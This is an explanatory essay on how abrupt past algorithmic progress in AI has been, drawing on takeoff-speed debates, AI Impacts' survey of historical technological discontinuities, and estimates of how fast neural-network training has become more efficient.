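# How discontinuous past algorithmic advances in AI have been

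## What counts as a discontinuity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved since the early 2010s mainly because developers have trained them with far more computing power and researchers have found methods that get better results from the same computing power. Improvement from better methods is called algorithmic progress, and many estimates also include improvement from better data. The best-known examples are AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012; AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016; the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are built on; AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins; and the reasoning models that appeared from 2024, which work through long chains of steps before they answer. Researchers disagree about whether these were sudden jumps, each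 due to a single insight, or the visible results of long refinement and growing budgets. Both sides use this history to forecast how abruptly AI might improve in future.

Disagreement over how discontinuous algorithmic advances have been is partly about the facts and partly about what "discontinuity" means. Two people can look at the same graph and disagree about whether it contains a jump because they drew different trend lines through the earlier points or have different events in mind.

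### Measuring a better method

Computing power, or compute, here means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss is its average prediction error, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls fairly regularly as models, datasets and compute grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from one or more of those quantities. For compute, a common form is

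L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, A sets the height of the curve above that floor and α sets how steeply it falls.

A better method has a lower loss curve. Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function f(C) such that the new method, trained with compute C/f(C), performs as well as the old method trained with compute C. For example, if the old method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^20, the gain at that point is 10. The old method is the reference algorithm, and a CEG can only be interpreted if the reference algorithm is specified. The gain is the same at every scale if the two curves have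 the same floor and steepness, but it grows with compute if the new curve is steeper.

Authors also differ on what they include in the "method". Gundlach and colleagues count the design of the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), the learning-rate schedule and the balance between model size and data. Davidson (2024), in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, prefers a wider term, "software progress", which covers every source of improvement other than compute, including prompting strategies and the tools that surround a model. He guesses that software progress accounted for about half of all AI progress over the five years before his talk. That guess and a CEG for a training method describe different quantities, so one can't be substituted for the other.

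A CEG also doesn't account for time, so it can't distinguish a sudden gain from a gradual one. Ten small changes spread over four years could multiply to a gain of 10, and so could one paper published on a single day.

### Years ahead of trend

The usual way to measure a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts (2019), a research group that looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology. The group measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It first calculates the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the trend so far. It then divides the newest step by that rate and subtracts the years that actually passed since the previous point.

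A measure might be 10, 20 and 40 in successive years, then 120 a year later. A straight line through the first and third points gives a trend of (40 − 10)/2 = 15 a year. On that trend, the increase of 80 is 5.3 years of progress in one year, so the result is 4.3 years ahead. If the trend is instead a doubling every year, the tripling from 40 to 120 is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years of progress, and the result is only 0.6 years ahead.

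In this example the doubling curve fits better, since it passes through all three early points while the straight line misses the middle one. Real records are usually short and noisy, and a line and an exponential often fit them about equally well. AI Impacts leaves the choice to the researcher's judgment and reassesses the trend as each new point comes in. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend, because a point can easily miss a line drawn through scattered data.

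Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends as much on the measure as on the curve fitted to past progress. An image classifier that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy has gained only one percentage point, but it has also halved its error rate. Compute-equivalent gains can also be converted into years of progress at the previous rate. If efficiency had been tripling every year and a new method then brought a tenfold gain within a year, that year would contain 2.1 years of progress, putting efficiency 1.1 years ahead of the trend. If efficiency had been growing by only 10% a year, the same gain would put it about 23 years ahead.

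AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" at ten years of progress and "large" at a hundred. For a quantity that doubles every year, a result ten years ahead of trend after a single year means a 2,048-fold increase; in the example above, the fourth reading would have to be 81,920. A fast-moving field can therefore have advances that its practitioners remember for decades but that fall far short of the ten-year threshold, so finding few ten-year discontinuities in AI is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it sounds. Subtracting elapsed time also makes discontinuities smaller. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once, its discontinuity is zero. That is reasonable if the century is only a gap in the data, but less so if there was really no progress before the jump.

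### Four meanings of "sudden"

People use "discontinuity" to mean a new idea, a jump in a score, a lasting change in the rate of progress, or the moment when the public takes notice. These are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but any of them can happen alone.

A sudden insight may not produce a sudden improvement in performance. If a new method's advantage grows with compute, its first test, on whatever machines its inventors can afford, may show it doing no better than the method it will eventually replace.

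A score can also jump with hardly any new idea behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects abrupt progress. In a September 2021 debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he said that AlphaGo contained very little innovation over earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano pointed to increased spending, since computer Go had gone from the work of single programmers to that of a large team at DeepMind. On either account, it would be a mistake to infer a conceptual breakthrough from the jump in playing strength.

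The rate of progress can change lastingly without a jump. If the measure that doubled each year from 10 to 40 then triples each year, it reaches 120, 360 and 1,080. Each tripling gains only about 0.6 years on the old doubling pace, but after three years the measure is nearly 1.8 years ahead, and the lead keeps growing. If the readings after 40 are instead 120, 240 and 480, the measure made one larger gain and then returned to its old pace. When the reading of 120 comes in, nobody can know which of these is happening. A faster rate also doesn't require a new idea, since it can come from a budget that starts to grow faster.

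An advance can look sudden to the public even if developers saw the model improve a little every month before its release. Yudkowsky said that Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021, had "suddenly popped into existence one day" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano replied that such models improve continuously as developers scale them up, and that the first demonstration was weak enough to be almost useless. Yudkowsky then clarified that he was comparing Codex with coding assistants already on offer, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI, so both descriptions can be true.

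### The rival expectations

The argument over whether AI will advance smoothly predates all the systems above except the earliest Go and chess programs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to advance gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Yudkowsky disagreed. In these debates, "takeoff" means the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms the world.

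Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the best-known statement of the gradual view. He argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first. That version will already be very useful, and people will pay for it. If a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody six months earlier could have raised half that sum to train one that merely transformed the world, and kept the profits. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also claims that AI applications have so far depended relatively little on key insights.

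His expectation depends on how much has already been spent on a problem. He told Yudkowsky that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them than when they have spent a lot. Progress on a neglected problem may therefore jump when a rich company takes it up, but progress on a crowded, well-funded one should not. For Go, he would plot playing strength against time or research spending and expect the trend roughly to continue, though he admitted that he did not know the history in much detail. More generally, he proposed tracking how fast the compute needed for a given task falls, or how fast the quality of results rises at a fixed level of spending. Yudkowsky thought the compute measure would be "cool" to have but doubted that it bore on anything important.

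Yudkowsky objects to inferring smooth outputs from smooth inputs. He grants that every advance has precursors. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower. Nuclear piles with neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are built almost identically, but the chain reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second. Chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for usefulness and that qualities nobody is optimizing can change very fast, whereas AI developers will aim at usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still proves that small design changes can greatly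 increase general ability.

These analogies refute the claim that precursors guarantee smoothness. They do not show how often AI methods behave like a nuclear pile, and Yudkowsky says his own scenario for sudden self-improvement only illustrates a possibility. He lists AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer as evidence from AI itself. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overestimates the discontinuity in board games. When the two discussed the subject again six days later, with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano asked whether the arrival of neural networks that evaluate positions would make a noticeable jump on a graph of chess-engine quality over time.

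A jump in a field with little earlier investment is thus compatible with both men's views, and AlphaGo may be such a case. A jump on a problem where well-funded teams had already worked hard is a better test. Yudkowsky thought he had found one in EfficientZero, a program that allegedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. In a later exchange with Christiano, he said that the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to the frontier of modern AI, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into the area. He added that he was having trouble finding out how many frames DeepMind's own program, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, we can't tell whether EfficientZero broke from an earlier trend.

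A more recent argument for abruptness relies less on past AI. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that today's large language models lack. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after the split from chimpanzees, yet it enabled people to invent farming and rocket ships. He expects that once someone finds this core and it begins to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people in essentially every domain) will take zero to 30 more person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

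Byrnes concedes that the record of other technologies is mostly against him. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that it is "rather rare" for a technology with extreme profit potential to gain massive new capabilities from a breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He would not see a smooth history of language models as strong evidence against his forecast. In a note of July 2026, he calls the popular picture of a long tail of algorithmic improvements somewhat misleading, and says that so far as it is true, it reflects the dependence of language models on data and compute, which his future method would not share. By this argument, most of the evidence about past AI neither weakens nor supports his forecast. The relevant episodes are the few in which the field replaced one kind of method with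 another. He mentions the change from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which process text one step at a time) to transformers, whose loss falls along a different curve as compute grows.

Some investors and researchers have already bet on new research directions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to pursue one. A small company could overtake rivals with far more compute if one new principle can bring an abrupt gain, but it starts far behind if gains come mainly from refinement and scale.

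## Surveys of past technologies and algorithms

Nuclear piles and wheeled suitcases show that a technology can jump ahead of its trend, but not how often this happens. Katja Grace and three colleagues tried to find out in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), which examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the size of ships to the price of books.

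### How AI Impacts chose and measured its cases

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. Some came from questions the group posted on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. It also offered a bounty, reported by Discover Magazine as $50 to $500, for examples. The group had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions, but favored measures of natural interest for which it could find data. It never finished investigating about fifty of the ninety.

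The researchers then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new point came. They looked especially for "large" jumps, of at least a hundred years, and Grace judged which jumps were "robust", meaning that they clearly departed from the trend.

Some results depended on the curve chosen as the expected trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 has eleven discontinuities of over ten years if the trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date. Land speed records have no ten-year discontinuity relative to a single straight line through the whole history, but four relative to a series of straight lines covering separate periods.

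### Ten large jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities in at least one measure, and another five that caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead, often a hundred, but the earlier record was too unclear for Grace to find the departure remarkable. The ten events with large discontinuities are listed below, with AI Impacts' estimates of the size of each discontinuity.

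| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
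| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

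Some of these are jumps only on a narrow measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and 20 (53%) had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, robust or not. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of progress in the average trend, and 38% in the trends that had one. The rest came from smaller steps and from jumps that Grace considered too unclear to count as robust. Several famous inventions made less difference than their reputation suggests. Penicillin caused no ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. The two AI trends, image recognition around the time of AlexNet and the ratings of chess programs,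 had no ten-year discontinuities.

### What caused them

Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The nuclear bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they used a new physical effect, releasing energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

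Spending also jumped, with the Manhattan Project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, surely far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The money, rather than the physics, might explain the discontinuity, though AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* raises the possibility that the physics led to the spending. Physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was possible from about 1939. If they could see that any bomb would require a huge outlay, there was no reason to spend a little each year.

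Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this jump between generations of weapons differs from the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear-pile analogy, which concerns a single pile. His analogy corresponds to one AI system suddenly becoming much more capable, and the history of explosives is not evidence for or against that.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because airplanes had gained enough range to make the trip. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Airplanes gradually became faster over the next sixteen years, but this had no effect on the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock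 and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liners.

Grace thinks observers could have predicted the similar jump in 1957 because rockets were gaining speed faster than airplanes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and the record would jump when rockets reached that speed. Likewise, a sudden result in AI is poor evidence of a sudden insight if the result depends on a steadily improving quality reaching some minimum level.

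The Great Eastern owed its size to unusual spending. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled its cargo holds and lost money on it for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The figure of 400 years ahead is among the less secure in the table. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with Royal Navy warships. If ship size followed a hyperbola, the lead shrinks to 11 to 13 years.

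Many of the measures that jumped were of features people don't want for their own sake, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends about product features, such as size or height, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. This fits Christiano's claim that qualities nobody is optimizing can change very fast, but product features are also easier to measure, so researchers are more likely to find jumps in them. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them, and whether jumps come more from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress". The second question is the one it would be most useful to answer for AI.

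### Jumps and changes of rate

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The pyramid of Djoser was the first of five successive record-breaking pyramids, which raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 meters to 146.5 meters. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

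Part of the association comes from the way AI Impacts measures discontinuities. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the materials discovered in 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. One year at the new rate equals almost 14 years at the old rate. An acceleration that sharp would count as a ten-year discontinuity even without a sudden jump. In this case there was also a jump, from around 30 kelvin to over 90.

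Rapid progress can also stop. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

### The base rate

AI Impacts went looking for abrupt trends, so it regards its percentages, including the 32% for large jumps, as at best a loose upper bound for technologies in general. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten large jumps come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, and the pyramid of Djoser counts in several measures of height. But the group examined some trends over only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it.

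Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took a different sample. He used 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it had plausibly had a discontinuity and how big it was. For example, he rated aviation's discontinuity "Big" because of the Wright brothers. He thought that 19 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the 19 discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample. Guessing that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, he estimated about a 10% chance that a technology has a large, robust discontinuity at some point.

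This avoids the worst of the selection problem but relies much more on one person's opinion. Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities would lead him to see too many. His yearly rates are even less certain than his totals. The average wait before a first big discontinuity is 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of a technology, or about a 0.1% chance a year. The average falls to 88 years, or about a 1% chance a year, when counted from 1750 (or from the start of the technology, if later) and with printing left out.

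In the comments on Sempere's write-up, one reader thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous was almost useless, since somebody with enough archives and variables can always find a smooth curve. The reader proposed asking instead whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups and their decisions. Sempere replied that he hadn't dismissed any discontinuities by finding smooth curves. For example, he counted radar as a discontinuity because its overall progress was so fast, even though it went through several steadily improving versions during the Second World War.

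An AI Impacts researcher compared the two samples, which had eight technologies in common. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausibly big discontinuities and one as a medium "maybe", while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three, all large and robust. The researcher added that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this by comparing broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, though the broad ones had more medium-sized jumps. Eight shared technologies are too few to show which base rate is closer to the truth.

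For AI, Sempere raised his estimate from about 10% to about 30%, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. He said that he was not doing this "in a principled way". A commenter objected that GPT-3's loss had continued an existing scaling law, so any jump would have been in spending rather than technology. The commenter also calculated that a secret project spending $1 trillion on a model, when ordinary projects cost about $100 million, would be slightly less than four years ahead of trend, because the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing so fast. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so its base rates provide little evidence about jumps of this size.

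### Algorithms with exact answers

The history of computer algorithms is a closer comparison for AI methods than ships or explosives. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case time complexity, which is how fast the maximum number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n.

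One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The original method, from 1977, takes about n³ steps, or 10^18 for a list of a million numbers. Within two years, one improvement cut this to n², a factor of a million for a list of that length, and another cut it to n log n, a further factor of about 50,000. In 1982, Kadane found a method that takes about n steps, a further factor of 20. Progress then stopped, because any correct method has to read all n numbers.

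The 113 families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after the first algorithm. Just under half had little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth improvement of computer hardware with algorithms, which "experience large, but infrequent improvements". The lack of progress in many families may mean nothing is left to gain. A keynote talk on the same research, *Algorithm Improvement*, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms with the best possible complexity.

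The gain from a better algorithm often grows with the size of the problem. In nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain is 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million items. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand and by 28% a year for problems of size one billion. In this respect, an improvement in complexity resembles a compute-equivalent gain that grows with the training budget.

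Sherry and Thompson find large steps partly because of what they count. A program that runs 20% faster after careful tuning has the same complexity, so it doesn't appear in their data. Versions that use less memory or spread the same work across many processors don't appear either. They did check whether ignoring constant factors exaggerates the gains, and in the 65% of algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the number of computational steps, the total improvement was nearly identical with or without those factors. But that check compares only the first and last algorithms in each family, so it doesn't show how many small refinements came between them.

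### Smooth averages and jumpy problems

An earlier survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered logic problems, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. It found that gains from better algorithms had generally been 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over a few years, with exceptions such as a jump in chess ratings after 2006.

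Her most detailed data come from competitions in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. She compared the best times on 189 problems that recurred in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. On average, they took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. Progress on individual problems was uneven. Some took almost as long as before, others took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took two to ten times longer.

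Improvement looks much more abrupt on a set of SAT problems that SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had selected to illustrate fast progress. Solvers failed on one of them after more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 but solved it in 0.21 seconds in 1996. Grace warns that problems selected in retrospect are less reliable evidence than competitions, whose organizers choose problems without knowing how much progress there will be. Histories of AI that start from famous breakthroughs may be unreliable for the same reason.

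The two surveys differ mainly because they measure different things. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson treat a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. By their measure, SAT solvers would have made no progress in the years when Grace found them getting 19% faster annually. Changes in complexity class are rare and large almost by definition, while contest results reflect any technique that makes solvers faster.

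### How far this applies to machine learning

Contest results are a closer match for machine learning than Sherry and Thompson's results. Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but they study only algorithms that guarantee an exactly correct answer. Neural networks give approximate answers, and much of their improvement comes from tuning and parallel computing, which Sherry and Thompson leave out. Their results make it plausible that large steps exist in computing generally and that gains can grow with scale, but don't show how often either happens in neural network training.

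Grace included machine learning, but her data end just as deep neural networks were taking over. She found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. For example, programs that analyze the grammar of sentences went from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, then only to about 93% by 2008, although the tests were not strictly comparable. The error rate still fell by about a third between 1992 and 2008. AI Impacts later warned that nobody had updated her findings since 2013 and that machine learning had generally made more progress since.

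Her report also includes an early account of AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest, from an email by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the type of network it used. He called the victory a "defining moment" for computer vision and said AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 25% for everyone else. But he described the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and credited its success to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. LeCun had reason to emphasize his own earlier work, but if he is right, the result depended more on engineering and computing power than on a new principle.

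Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, considers whether this is because there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them until they have faster computers. Steady growth in hardware would then produce fairly steady growth in algorithms. It could also produce an occasional jump when computers became fast enough for an idea that researchers had known about for years. The post proposes testing this explanation by checking whether algorithms that run in parallel keep improving as fast as before, since gains in single-processor speed had slowed but gains in parallel hardware had not.

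## Statistical estimates of how fast AI training has become more efficient

Since Grace's 2013 survey, several researchers have estimated how fast the compute needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance has fallen. Their estimates range from 1.7-fold to about 60-fold a year. Most come from fitting a smooth curve to past results, which gives an average rate but little information about jumps.

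### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and a series of later image classifiers, mostly with open-source code, and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The target was 79.1% top-five accuracy, meaning the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

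They measured each network separately, so the size of each step is visible. Compared with AlexNet, GoogLeNet (2014) was 4.3 times as efficient, MobileNet (2017) 11 times, the two versions of ShuffleNet (2017 and 2018) 21 and 25 times, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times. GoogLeNet was the largest step. At the average pace of the whole series, a 4.3-fold gain would take 2.8 years. GoogLeNet came about two years after AlexNet, so it was less than a year ahead of that pace. The first ShuffleNet nearly doubled MobileNet's efficiency within the same year, so it was at most a little more than a year ahead. Both are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

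The sizes of these steps are uncertain. AlexNet's accuracy had almost stopped rising after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also gave the later networks a smoother learning-rate schedule, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, as much as most of the steps did.

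A more serious limitation is that the series starts with AlexNet. It can't show whether AlexNet itself was a jump, because nobody measured how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown think first-time achievements like this probably account for more algorithmic progress than later reductions in the compute needed to match them. They suggest that DQN, an earlier DeepMind method for learning video games, could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

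They found faster progress in machine translation. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with 61 times less compute. It matched GNMT, which was only about a year older than the transformer, with 9 times less. These figures suggest that efficiency grew about 7-fold in the two years or so between Seq2Seq and GNMT, or about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 9-fold gain would have taken about 2.3 years, so the transformer was about 1.3 years ahead of trend. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different levels of translation quality.

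### Fitting a curve to published results

Retraining old networks is laborious, and the result depends heavily on the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead collected published ImageNet results, estimated the compute and data used for each, and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from "effective compute" and "effective data". Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows by a constant percentage each year, and effective data is defined the same way. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months.

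Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap between their halving time of nine months and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target by later standards. An old network can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. In a separate check, they found a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy (counting only the network's first guess), but less than one month for 88%.

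The researchers assumed a constant yearly rate rather than inferring it from the data. An equation with a separate efficiency level for each year could have shown jumps, but they had too few results, most of them from later years, to estimate one reliably. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace of innovation "has actually been constant".

### The estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the same approach for text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They combined published results with their own evaluations of 25 models, which gave them about 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. To limit the influence of any one paper, they used at most three models from each in the main analysis. Every model had a score on at least one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank.

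They started from a scaling law for transformers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training text. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. The researchers set the floor, E, to zero in their preferred version because they couldn't estimate it well.

Next, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

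N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the date of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A model from a later year thus gets the loss that a larger model with more data would have had in the reference year. Substituting these quantities into the scaling law gives the equation that they fitted:

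L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

Parameter efficiency doubles when e^(aT) = 2, so its doubling time is T = ln 2/a, and the doubling time for data efficiency is ln 2/b. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

T_C = ln 2/(a + b)

The fitted coefficients imply values of about 0.06 for a and 0.9 for b, which give an efficiency doubling time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Refitting the model on many random resamplings of the data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold per year. The separate values of a and b are much less certain than their sum. In some resamplings nearly all the progress came from better use of data, and in others from better use of parameters.

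Ho and colleagues then estimated how much the transformer had contributed. They multiplied the whole predicted loss by an extra factor for transformers only, and fitted that factor to the data. Transformers had about 4.6% lower loss than other models of the same size, training data and date. To convert this into compute, they calculated how much smaller a transformer and its dataset could be while still matching the loss of another type of model. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain was 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 45.7) at 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest models at the time.

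A 7.2-fold gain equals almost exactly two years of progress at the fitted rate. If it arrived all at once, on top of the usual yearly improvement, the transformer put language modeling about two years ahead of trend, but the fit doesn't show that it did. The fit compares 103 transformers from several years with 127 other models, mostly older types such as LSTMs, so the extra factor also includes the effects of any other consistent differences between the two groups. For instance, the transformers may have had more preceding text to work with when predicting each word, which Ho and colleagues didn't control for.

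### What a constant rate hides

An equation with a constant yearly rate describes any history as steady growth. Suppose that a single discovery made training 60 times as efficient and nothing else improved over eleven years, about the period that Ho and colleagues studied. The average gain would be 60^(1/11), or 1.45-fold a year, the same as if efficiency had risen 45% every year. A least-squares line through evenly spaced data would also show steady growth, though at a somewhat higher rate, up to 1.75-fold a year if the discovery came in the middle of the period. An average doubling time of eight months is therefore compatible with either smooth progress or a few large jumps.

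A jump could also be hard to see in the distances between the actual results and the fitted curve, because those distances are large. When Ho and colleagues left each model out of the fit in turn and predicted its loss from the others, the mean squared error was 0.0486, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.22. They estimate that one year of better methods lowers perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 10%, which means the loss falls by about 0.1. A single model's result can therefore easily be two years of progress above or below the curve, which is as much as the estimated gain from the transformer. Averaging over many models would reduce this noise, but there are few results from before 2017.

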